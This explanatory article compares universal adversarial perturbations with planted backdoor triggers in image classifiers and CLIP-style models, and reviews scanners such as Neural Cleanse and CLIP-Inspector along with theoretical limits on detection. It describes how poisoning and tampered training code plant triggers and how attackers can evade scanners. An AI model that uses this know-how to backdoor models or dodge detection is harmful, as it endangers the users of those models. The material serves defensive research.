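# Universal adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers: how they overlap and how to tell them apart

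## What universal perturbations and backdoor triggers are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "toaster". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes these weights on labelled example pictures. For a picture $x$, the network computes one score per class, and its decision $k(x)$ is the class with the highest score. An attacker can use a single fixed pattern to corrupt that decision in two ways. The attacker can take a finished network and compute a change to the input that makes the network misclassify most pictures. This change is called a universal adversarial perturbation. Alternatively, the attacker can interfere before the network is finished, so that it gives a chosen answer whenever a chosen pattern appears.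 This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

### One change for every picture

Early work on adversarial perturbations dealt with changes made to measure: a slight adjustment to one picture, with a new computation for the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one change could serve for all of them. They looked for an array of pixel changes $v$ that meets two constraints:

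$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The first constraint caps the size of $v$, which for $p=\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value. The second requires the prediction to change on at least a share $1-\delta$ of pictures drawn from $\mu$, the distribution of natural images. The algorithm runs through a sample of pictures. Whenever the current $v$ leaves a prediction unchanged, the algorithm adds to $v$ the smallest perturbation that would change that prediction, then brings $v$ back within the cap.

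When each pixel's change is capped at 10, on a scale where the largest pixel value in a picture averages about 250, people can hardly see the perturbation. In 2016, such perturbations changed the predictions of six then-current networks on 78 to 94 percent of 50,000 test pictures from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. A perturbation computed for one network (VGG-19) also changed more than half of the predictions of each of the other five. Many later papers built on this result, including *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020). *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) still uses essentially the same definition and lists transfer between networks as a known characteristic of these perturbations.

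The 2016 work also found that a single network has many universal perturbations. Reshuffling the sample produced five for the same network, nearly uncorrelated with one another. Most of the misclassified pictures were assigned to a few "dominant" classes, so a perturbation can look targeted even when the search that produced it had no target class.

An attacker can also ask for a destination outright. A targeted universal perturbation replaces the second constraint with

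$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[k(x+v)=t\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $t$ is the target class. The best-known version of the targeted attack gives up on faint changes to every pixel and overwrites a small area completely. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a patch $p$ that solves

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,r,\,l}\big[\log \Pr(t\mid A(p,x,l,r))\big].$$

The operator $A$ rotates and scales the patch by $r$ and pastes it into picture $x$ at location $l$. Averaging over pictures makes the patch universal, and averaging over locations, sizes and angles lets it still work after being printed and photographed. In one demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. The patch worked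 much better than a picture of a real toaster pasted into the scene, so it isn't just a small image of the target.

Brown and colleagues point out that changing one pixel is enough to make a network misclassify most 32-by-32-pixel pictures if the attacker can tailor the change to each picture and accept any wrong answer. A single patch that must work on all pictures, in all positions, and produce one chosen class has to be far larger. For example, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) used circular toaster patches sized at 5 percent of the image against the network ResNet-50.

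### A pattern put in during training

Many users don't train their own networks. They pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, and Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed what a dishonest supplier could do with that trust. Write $k^*$ for the decision of the model the supplier hands over, $y$ for the correct class, $\tau$ for the trigger and $x\oplus\tau$ for a picture with the trigger applied. In the form that Wang and Zhao give, the backdoor has to meet two conditions:

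$$\Pr\big[k^*(x)=y\big]\ge 1-\alpha, \qquad \Pr\big[k^*(x\oplus\tau)=t\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both small. The first condition is normal accuracy on clean inputs, and it is what hides the attack: a buyer who checks the model on ordinary test pictures sees nothing wrong. The second says that the trigger sends pictures to the target class. The usual measure of the second is the attack success rate,

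$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr\big[k^*(x\oplus\tau)=t\ \big|\ y\neq t\big],$$

which leaves out pictures that belong to the target class anyway. This is a stricter count than the 78 to 94 percent above, where any change of label was a success. The two kinds of figure often stand side by side in the literature, and they don't measure the same thing.

Gu and colleagues planted their triggers by poisoning the training data with pictures that carried the trigger and a false label. On handwritten digits, the poisoned networks' error rate on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead tampered with a piece of the training code, without seeing the data or the resulting model. Changing a single pixel then made an ImageNet network classify pictures as "hen" 99 percent of the time, while its accuracy on clean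 pictures went from 69.1 to 68.9 percent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, later built poisoned models for language, object detection and game-playing agents too.

Some planted triggers don't resemble universal perturbations. In TrojAI, some triggers worked only on pictures of one class, only at one place in the picture or only in one colour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a text classifier rate any film review as positive if it mentioned a certain director, so the attacker didn't have to alter the input. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) makes the model assign triggered pictures at random to a set of wrong classes. The confusion with universal perturbations arises with the simplest and most studied kind of backdoor, in which one pattern makes the model assign pictures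 of every other class to a single target class.

### One sticker, two histories

Suppose a car's classifier mistakes a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Published experiments point to two quite different ways this could happen.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked a small trained network that nobody had tampered with. It classified US road signs with 91 percent accuracy. They used full access to its weights to compute where to put black and white stickers and what the stickers should look like. With the stickers on a real stop sign, the network classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in all the stationary test pictures and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from an approaching car. These rates count only pictures that the network classified correctly without the stickers. The pattern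 is universal over distances and viewing angles, but they made it for one sign.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (Etim and Szefer, 2025) later tested stickers that work across different signs. It placed plain black or white rectangles at the same spot on stop, yield and merge signs, and searched for effective positions using only the network's outputs. Nearly every combination worked, and the most common wrong label was "pedestrian crossing", a pattern similar to the dominant classes reported in 2016. The evidence is thin because the tests used only three pictures and one old network, and some stickers were so large that they may simply have hidden the sign. The most effective single black sticker measured 40 by 50 percent of the sign's dimensions.

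Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector by adding pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, labelled as speed-limit signs, to its training data. The poisoned model classified 90.3 percent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for an unpoisoned model. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the poisoned model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. Pictures of a flower or a bomb worked just as well as triggers. The square did not have this effect without poisoning. In a companion experiment, it reduced the unpoisoned model's accuracy from 90 to 82 percent, and that of a model poisoned to give random wrong answers to 1.3 percent.

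To a bystander the two events look the same. The differences lie in what the attacker had to do beforehand.

| | Universal perturbation or patch | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and when | Anyone, once the model is finished | Someone in the supply chain, before the model reaches its user |
| Access needed | The model's weights, or sometimes only its answers | A way to alter the data, the training code or the weights |
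| Who chooses the pattern | The optimization; the attacker sets limits and perhaps a target class | The attacker |
| Who else can use it | Anyone with a copy, to some extent on other models too | Anyone who learns the pattern, on that model and some models derived from it |
| Typical size | 10 of about 250 brightness levels on every pixel (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2016), or a patch of around 5 percent of the picture (2022) | From one pixel (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) to a Post-it on a road sign (Gu and colleagues, 2017) |
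| Typical success | 78–94 percent of pictures change to some other class (2016) | 90–94 percent of stop signs (2017) or 99 percent of ImageNet pictures (2020) reach the target class |

The row on other users matters in practice. Brown and colleagues warned that one person could compute a patch and post it online for others to print. A planted trigger spreads through copies of the model. When Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network trained on US road signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 percent.

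Wu and Zhang make a similar comparison and describe the effect of universal perturbations as uncontrolled and random. That fits untargeted perturbations at most, and even their effect doesn't look random, because they push many images into a few dominant classes. It doesn't fit the toaster patch, whose makers chose the target class in advance, so a fixed target class isn't enough to identify a backdoor.

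### The likeness, as researchers saw it in 2020

In May 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called the backdoors known until then "weaker versions" of universal perturbations, because the attacker gets the same effect but has to change the model as well as the input. They added that backdoor researchers had mostly failed to acknowledge this link. They granted that backdoors have some advantages, because a trigger can be much smaller and can switch a model to a different task. They also noticed that trigger inversion, a defence that uses optimization to look for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign clean pictures to a given class, is in effect a search for adversarial patches. Such a defence makes sense only if the patches that exist in clean models are big and planted triggers are small. They thought the designers had relied on that intuition without stating it.

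Two other works from July 2020 also made the connection. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) found that perturbations show Trojan (backdoor) behaviour whether they are computed for single pictures or for all pictures at once, and used this finding to build a detection method. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), called the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has much the same effect as a backdoor but is an intrinsic property of the model, whether or not anyone tampered with it. The review noted that an attacker can pick any trigger, whereas the model determines what a universal patch looks like. It also noted that triggers usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular class.

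The first of those differences has since become less clear. An attacker who can choose any trigger can choose one that looks like a universal perturbation, and Wang and Zhao list a number of published backdoor attacks that do this, including several whose papers don't mention it. They think it debatable whether some of these count as backdoors, since a proper trigger should have little effect on an unaltered model. The difference in success rates is only a tendency, and there is no agreed threshold above which a pattern is too effective to be natural.

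The definition also has a gap, because neither of its two conditions for a backdoor concerns how the model was made. A clean model that is accurate on ordinary pictures meets both conditions once someone has computed a strong targeted patch for it, even though nobody planted anything. The patch is a natural trigger, a pattern that works like a planted one. In their chapter on such cases, Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent, although the same document's summary uses "natural Trojans". The choice of word depends on the model's history. Someone who has only the finished model and a few test pictures may find a small universal pattern but can't look up whether it was planted.

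## How scanners search for a small universal pattern

The simplest kind of backdoor uses one planted trigger to send pictures of every class to a single target class. If a model has such a backdoor, then a small pattern with that effect exists, and optimization may find it. The target class is unknown, so the search has to try every class in turn. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a scanner based on this idea, and most later trigger-inversion methods descend from it. The user needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but not the training data or an example of the trigger.

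### One search per class

The search has two unknowns. One is a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The other is a pattern $d$, which holds a colour for every pixel. Together they change a clean picture $x$ into

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot d,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original picture stays as it was. Where it is 1, the pattern covers the picture completely, and a value of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the original. For a suspected target class $t$, Neural Cleanse then solves

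$$\min_{m,d}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log \Pr(t\mid x')\big]+\lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

The first term is small when the model confidently assigns the altered pictures to $t$. The second term penalizes size. The L1 norm $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of all mask values, so for a mask of only zeros and ones it equals the number of overwritten pixels. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty, and Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that the pattern moves more than 99 percent of the clean pictures into $t$. It then repeats the search for the next class. On a face recognizer with 1,283 classes, this took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total.

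The first term should look familiar. To make the toaster patch, Brown and colleagues maximized the average of $\log\Pr(t\mid\cdot)$ over patched pictures, which is the same as minimizing it with a minus sign. They fixed the shape of the patch and varied its position, scale and angle at random. Neural Cleanse uses one position for all pictures and lets the optimization choose the place, the shape and the size. Because of the 99 percent rule, it is in effect looking for

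$$\min_{m,d}\ \|m\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr_x\big[k(x')=t\big]\ \ge\ 0.99 .$$

The scanner minimizes the size of a pattern at a fixed success rate, whereas an attacker making a targeted universal perturbation maximizes the success rate under a size limit. Both produce a targeted universal patch. Neither search depends on how the model was made, so the scanner will return a pattern for a clean model too.

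So the argument for tampering has to come from the size. Write $s_i$ for the norm of the smallest pattern that sends pictures to class $i$, and $|T|$ for the size of a trigger planted for class $t$. Wang and colleagues reason that

$$s_t\ \le\ |T|\ \ll\ \min_{i\neq t}s_i .$$

The first inequality is nearly true by definition, because the planted trigger is itself a working pattern, so the smallest working pattern can't be larger than the trigger. The second is an empirical assumption that attackers plant small triggers and that all other classes need much bigger patterns. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov later thought they hadn't, but they support it only with a sketch of decision boundaries and their experiments.

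They also knew of universal perturbations, although early in the paper they distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks by saying that an adversarial change works on only one picture. Near the end they cite the 2016 universal perturbations and the toaster patch, but set both aside as "a different threat model" because those attacks assume a clean model. This is an odd reason for a scanner, since its user doesn't yet know whether the model is clean.

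### Comparing the classes

After the last search there is one norm per class. Let $M$ be their median. The anomaly index of class $c$ is

$$A_c=\frac{|s_c-M|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-M|}.$$

The denominator measures spread using medians, which keep one extreme norm from distorting it. The factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, and reports the model as poisoned if it flags at least one class.

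Suppose a ten-class model yields the norms 62, 58, 71, 66, 60, 75, 64, 69, 68 and 21. The median is 65. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 44, and their median is 4.5. Multiplying 4.5 by 1.4826 gives 6.67. The last class has an anomaly index of 44 / 6.67 = 6.6, far above the threshold.

Now suppose that nobody tampered with the model and that the last class has a natural trigger with a norm of 50. The median and the scaled deviation stay the same, so the index is 15 / 6.67 = 2.25, and the scanner still flags the class, even though 50 is only 14 percent smaller than the next smallest norm, 58. With the other nine norms unchanged, any norm below about 51.7 would be flagged. The index measures only how unusual a class is within its own model, so it can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural trigger.

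The anomaly index is unreliable for models with very few classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index of a two-class model is always 0.67. The median of two norms is their midpoint, so both norms are equally far from it. The ratio of either norm's distance to the median distance is therefore 1, and dividing by 1.4826 gives 0.67. As a result, no two-class model can be flagged, however obvious its backdoor is. The index is hardly more reliable with three classes. If the norms are 40, 60 and 65, the smallest has an index of 2.70, but changing the largest to 70 lowers that index to 1.35, even though the suspicious pattern is the same.

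### Many classes, many chances

Two standard deviations may sound like a strict threshold, but the scanner applies it to every class. An idealized calculation shows what this can do. Assume that the norms of a clean model are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are known. Any one norm then falls more than two standard deviations below the mean with a probability of 0.0228. For $K$ classes, the chance that at least one does so is

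$$1-(1-0.0228)^K .$$

The chance of a false alarm is about 21 percent for ten classes and about 63 percent for 43, the number in a widely used set of German traffic signs. In practice, the scanner has to estimate the centre and spread from the norms, which would make false alarms even more frequent for ten classes.

The 95 percent figure associated with an index of 2 is the share of a normal distribution that lies within two standard deviations of the mean, so it describes how rarely one ordinary class strays that far. The probability that a flagged model is poisoned is a different quantity, which depends on the number of classes and on how many of the scanned models are poisoned. Papers often confuse the two. Wang and colleagues wrote that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95 percent probability of being an outlier, and that an index above 3 means a more than 99.7 percent probability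 that the model is poisoned. Qiu and colleagues applied the lower threshold to whole models, writing that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95 percent likely to contain a backdoor.

Real norms don't follow the idealized calculation closely. In the 2019 experiments, all six poisoned models had an index above 3, and all five clean models stayed below 2. Two of the clean models were face recognizers with 1,283 and 2,622 classes, and under the calculation, models that large would almost certainly produce a false alarm. One likely reason for the difference is that norms can't be negative and their distribution is lopsided, as Wang and colleagues note in a footnote. Classes also share visual features, so their norms are unlikely to be independent.

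In the poisoned version of the 1,283-class model, the scanner flagged the true target class and 23 classes that nobody had poisoned, close to the 29 that the calculation predicts. Wang and colleagues didn't consider this a problem, because those classes were easier to reach than the rest and a warning about them could be useful. That is fair if the purpose is to find weak spots, but if the purpose is to find tampering, 23 of the 24 flags were wrong.

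The method did worse in later tests. In 2022 Qiu and colleagues ran it on four deep networks, each trained separately on ten object classes and on the 43 traffic signs. They made a clean and a poisoned model for each combination, giving eight pairs. The planted triggers were plain white shapes covering 3.5 percent of the picture, well within what the method should handle. It classified both models correctly in one pair. In two traffic-sign pairs it flagged both models, and in the other five pairs it flagged neither.

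Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, retested Neural Cleanse on 1,200 poisoned and 210 clean models. It caught all 20 poisoned digit classifiers, but only 53 to 70 percent of the poisoned models on three harder datasets, where many triggers were not patches. It raised false alarms on 13.81 percent of the clean models, even though they had retuned the threshold for each combination of network and dataset. To save time on the two datasets with the most classes, they searched only for the presumed target class, so their figures can't show how false alarms grow with the number of classes.

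### The recovered pattern and the planted one

When a scanner flags a class, it also returns a picture of the supposed trigger. The 2019 results support treating this picture as the trigger an attacker planted, for the simplest attacks. In four models poisoned in the manner of Gu and colleagues, the search returned a pattern in the same place as the planted square and somewhat smaller. On the traffic signs, for example, the planted trigger had a norm of 16 and the recovered one 14.71.

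The other two models came from a different attack, in which the attacker picks a few internal units of the network, designs a trigger that strongly activates them and retrains the model. For these models, the search returned patterns that didn't look like the planted triggers and appeared in different places. Their norms were 311 and 574, compared with 3,481 and 3,598 for the originals. Wang and colleagues concluded that the search had found a more compact way to set off the same backdoor.

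Their own measurements leave some doubt that the two patterns rely on the same units. They compared the 1 percent of units that mattered most for each pattern. In the four simpler models, the overlap (shared units divided by all units in either set) was between 0.58 and 0.89. In the other two, it was 0.10 and 0.12. In one of those two models, they switched off the 30 percent of units that responded most to the recovered pattern. The recovered pattern's attack success rate fell to 10.1 percent, while the planted trigger's stayed at 87.3 percent. Retraining the model to ignore the recovered pattern did disable the planted trigger, but retraining on clean pictures alone worked almost as well.

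Even in a poisoned model, the search may return a pattern other than the one the attacker planted. It can also return a pattern for the wrong class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports an experiment in which *Neural Cleanse* found a pattern that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned, and connects this problem with universal adversarial perturbations.

### What the search takes for granted

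The method assumes that few classes are targets and that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels that works on pictures of all other classes. Wang and colleagues tested most of these assumptions in 2019 by planting backdoors that violated them.

| Assumption | Backdoor that violates it | Result in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is small | White squares of increasing size | Missed above 14 by 14 pixels on 32-by-32 traffic signs; detected up to 18 percent of the picture for digits and 39 percent for the 1,283 faces |
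| Few target classes | A separate trigger for each of several classes | Very hard to detect beyond 8 of 43 traffic signs; detected up to 3 of 10 digits |
| One trigger per target class | Nine squares in different places, all for one class | One run found one trigger; three rounds of search and repair brought all nine below 5 percent success |
| Works on all source classes | A trigger for one pair of digits | Found after a separate search for every pair of classes, which multiplies the cost by the number of classes |

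The largest trigger a scanner can detect depends on how big the clean classes' patterns are. In models with more classes, it generally takes a bigger pattern to push every picture into a given clean class, so a bigger planted trigger still stands out as small. When a model had several target classes, the search still recovered a pattern for each that was smaller than those of the clean classes, but there were too many small patterns for any to count as an outlier.

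These tests all cover ways for an attacker to escape detection, not the case of a clean model with an unusually small natural trigger. Most later work has also focused on evasion, although some scanners add a step meant to discard natural triggers.

One way researchers improved scanners was by improving the optimization. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) showed that Neural Cleanse often fails to find the smallest pattern. Because it multiplies the mask by the pattern, the optimization gets stuck in poor solutions that change hundreds of pixels very slightly. The paper's method, Pixel, replaces the mask with two variables for every pixel, one for brightening and one for darkening. It passes each variable through a curve that is flat at both ends, so the optimization can settle at either "no change" or "full change". The penalty then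 pushes as many pixels as possible to "no change".

The difference was large and easiest to see on clean models. To make an untampered ten-class network classify planes as dogs, Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66 percent of the test pictures, while Pixel changed 39 and succeeded on 83 percent. On a downloaded ImageNet model, Pixel needed to change 432 to 822 of about 50,000 pixels to make the model classify most pictures of a turtle or a cat as another chosen class. That is around 1 percent of the picture, about the size of the triggers that Wang and colleagues had planted. These natural triggers only had to work on one source class, which is an easier task, and they succeeded less often than planted ones usually do. Still, they are evidence that small triggers can exist in a model without anyone planting them.

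Tao and colleagues treat the universal adversarial perturbation as another algorithm for finding a small universal pattern. They compared it with Neural Cleanse and Pixel, capping its change to each pixel at 8 of 255 brightness levels. It moved at most 14 percent of the ImageNet pictures to the chosen class. Under that cap, changing every pixel faintly was much less effective at reaching a particular class than changing a few pixels strongly.

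Pixel also found backdoors that Neural Cleanse had missed. The WaNet attack uses a slight warping of the whole picture as its trigger, so there is no fixed patch to recover. On four WaNet models, the anomaly index was between 1.03 and 1.74 with Neural Cleanse and between 2.25 and 3.15 with Pixel. Tao and colleagues think the poisoned models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a few pixels can imitate. Because all four models were poisoned, the result doesn't show how often Pixel raises false alarms. A better optimizer also finds smaller patterns for clean classes, so it improves a scanner only if it widens the gap between clean and backdoored classes.

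Others dropped the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, pointed out that the older searches miss triggers such as a change of image style. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, then made the representation of the picture part of the search:

$$x'=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot d\big).$$

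Here $\phi$ maps the image to another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ maps it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If the trigger is a photo filter or a warp, a different $\phi$ may make it small and fixed. Two auxiliary neural networks serve as $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$, and the search trains them together with the mask and the pattern.

Without further restrictions, this freer search yields general transformations that have nothing to do with the planted backdoor, as the UNICORN paper acknowledges. UNICORN therefore requires that the altered picture still look like the original, and that a small part of the network's internal activity, 10 percent by default, be enough to force the target class whatever the rest of the picture contains. Across eight kinds of attack, the recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60 percent. This is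 good evidence that the search can find many kinds of planted trigger, but weaker evidence that a trigger it finds was planted, because natural triggers can also have high success rates.

### Searching vision-language models

Recent work has moved to models such as CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class and picks the class whose caption scores highest. A company with little data can pay a provider to adapt CLIP by "prompt tuning". The provider leaves the large image and text networks unchanged and trains only a small network that adjusts the captions to each picture. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that small network.

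Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, built a scanner for this case. They argue that older inversion methods are known to converge on universal adversarial noise instead of planted backdoors, and that this causes false alarms. Their own search is nonetheless for a universal perturbation in the classic sense. For each class $c$ it looks for one faint change $v$ to the whole picture that solves

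$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell_c(x+v)-\max_{j\neq c}\ell_j(x+v)\Big],$$

where $\ell_j$ is the score for class $j$. In words, it makes class $c$ beat its strongest rival by as wide a margin as possible, while no pixel value changes by more than 4 of 255 levels. The pictures are 1,000 unlabelled photographs that belong to none of the classes.

Since the perturbation has the same size cap for every class, CLIP-Inspector compares how well it works rather than how large it is. It records how often the perturbation succeeds on fresh pictures and how low the optimization loss was, converts both into standard deviations from the average over classes, and combines them into one score per class. It flags a class as poisoned if its score is at least two standard deviations above the others. This method relies on faint patterns failing on clean classes, whereas Neural Cleanse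 relies on clean classes requiring large patterns. In tests of one attack on four datasets, the recovered perturbation succeeded on 91 percent of pictures for the planted target class and on under 5 percent, on average, for the others.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models, one clean and four poisoned for each of ten datasets, and it classified 47 correctly. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. Random guessing would give 0.5. Across the 50 models, CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged 3 classes, Pixel 55 and Neural Cleanse 140.

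These results are strong, with two reservations. First, only ten of the models were clean, and one of those produced a false alarm. With 50 classes and a threshold of two standard deviations, the idealized calculation predicts false alarms on 68 percent of clean models. The real scores clearly produce fewer false alarms than independent normal draws would, but ten models are too few to estimate the difference. Second, the scan covered at most 50 classes per model, and Jindal and colleagues made sure that the true target was among them. For an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes, an auditor who didn't know the target would have to scan many more.

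CLIP can in principle take any caption, so in its general form there isn't even a complete list of classes to go through. In February 2026 Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, presented a way around this that uses a universal perturbation as a probe. They compute an untargeted one, which only has to make the model wrong, and look at where the pictures end up. The suspected target class is the one whose share of predictions rises most:

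$$\hat t=\arg\max_y\big[P_{\text{perturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big].$$

In a model with a backdoor for "mushroom", the share of pictures classified as mushrooms rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", which is also a mushroom. InverTune then searches for a mask and a pattern for the suspected class alone, with extra terms that keep the altered picture close to the original.

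Sun and colleagues suggest that a perturbation optimized without a target class can still move images into the attacker's target class because the backdoor leaves a shortcut in the model, a direction in which a small change to the input moves any image a long way towards that class. An optimizer searching for the smallest change that causes errors will find this shortcut. Sun and colleagues also offer a theorem that the universal perturbation is "functionally equivalent" to the planted trigger, but they assume that the shortcut is the most efficient way to cause an error, which is most of what needs proving.

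Their repair experiments suggest a looser connection. After the most sophisticated of the six attacks they tried, the planted trigger worked on 98.36 percent of pictures. Retraining the model with the recovered mask and pattern reduced this to 0.49 percent, while retraining with the universal perturbation only reduced it to 54.33 percent. Pictures with the perturbation and pictures with the trigger also formed separate clusters inside the model, so the model processes the two patterns differently even though both lead to the same class.

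InverTune repairs a model that its user already suspects of having a backdoor. Its first step always selects a class, because some class must have the largest rise in any model. Sun and colleagues write that clean models spread adversarial examples roughly evenly over the classes, which would make a rise like the mushroom one evidence of a backdoor. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found dominant classes in clean ImageNet networks in 2016, which suggests that clean models can also favor certain classes.

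## Mathematical results on whether planted triggers can be recognized

Trigger inversion relies on planted triggers being smaller than natural ones, which is often true but not guaranteed. Several theoretical papers examine whether any method could recognize a planted trigger without assumptions about the attacker or the data, and their results are mostly negative. The papers differ in what the detector can see (the training data, the finished model or only the model's outputs) and in what the attacker may do.

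### A backdoor as one more feature of the data

Many defences treat poisoned training pictures as outliers. This idea comes from robust statistics, where methods for finding outliers have guarantees only if the clean data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody has such a description of photographs. They argued that without one, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

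They first planted a natural-looking trigger by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. They didn't change the labels, which were still correct. A network trained on these data leaned towards "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. They then pointed to triggers that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet data classify it as "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, adding deer antlers to a picture of something else pushes the classification towards "deer".

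The conclusion follows because an honest photographer who happened to collect many cats in hats could end up with exactly the same dataset as the attacker. A detection method would receive the same input in both cases and have to return the same result, so it would be wrong in one of them.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue this from examples and don't turn the argument into a theorem or define "indistinguishable" formally. The argument rules out a method that is right about every possible dataset, but it doesn't show that typical planted triggers resemble natural features. For example, a red square on wrongly labelled pictures is much easier to suspect than a hat on a cat.

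Every defence therefore has to assume something. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, which a hat need not be. Other defences assume that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster inside the network, or that training on them doesn't help the model with clean pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, let $g_\phi(n)$ be a model's average output on pictures with feature $\phi$ when exactly $n$ other pictures with that feature were in its training data. The output measures how strongly the model favours the label that the picture carries in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

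$$s_\phi(n)=g_\phi(n+1)-g_\phi(n).$$

If there are $p$ poisoned pictures and each model trains on a random share $\rho$ of the data, the assumption is that the trigger feature $\phi_\tau$ satisfies

$$s_{\phi_\tau}(\rho p)\ \ge\ \delta+s_\phi(\rho p)$$

for some $\delta>0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that occurs in $p$ pictures. The reasoning is that a model ignores the trigger if it has seen no poisoned pictures and obeys it if it has seen all of them, so its output must rise steeply somewhere in between. And if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

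Khaddaj and colleagues trained many models on random subsets of the data and, for each picture, fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output on it from the list of other pictures in that model's subset. They proved that, under this assumption, if the formulas' errors are small enough relative to $\delta$, the poisoned pictures are exactly the group of $p$ pictures with the highest estimated strength. Finding that group exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search and removed the top-scoring 10 percent of the data.

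They tested this in 2023 on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each. In one version, 1.5 percent of the pictures were poisoned, and a network trained on all the pictures classified only 19.9 percent of triggered pictures correctly. After the removal, a newly trained network classified 85.1 percent of them correctly, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.6 to 85.1 percent. The assumption held in seven versions but failed in the eighth, where 5 percent of the pictures were poisoned. Half of the poisoned pictures were already enough for the full effect, so adding one more changed nothing. Training on 30 percent of the data at a time, instead of half, solved the problem. An effective trigger therefore has to show a strong effect at some amount of training data, but not necessarily the amount the defender uses.

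The method also assumes that the dataset contains poisoned pictures. A clean dataset has a strongest feature too, and the method would remove the pictures with that feature. Locating poisoned pictures in a dataset that has some, as this method does, is easier than deciding whether a dataset has any.

### From the training data to the finished model

An auditor of someone else's model usually doesn't have the training data, but the negative half of the argument still applies. If the attacker and the honest photographer have the same dataset and use the same training procedure, they get the same model, apart from the randomness of training. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) give the general reason in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Someone who has the data can always train a model on them and then apply any method that needs only a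 model, so a backdoor that can't be recognized from the data can't be recognized from the model either.

The positive half doesn't carry over, since the method of Khaddaj and colleagues needs the training set and a great many retrained models.

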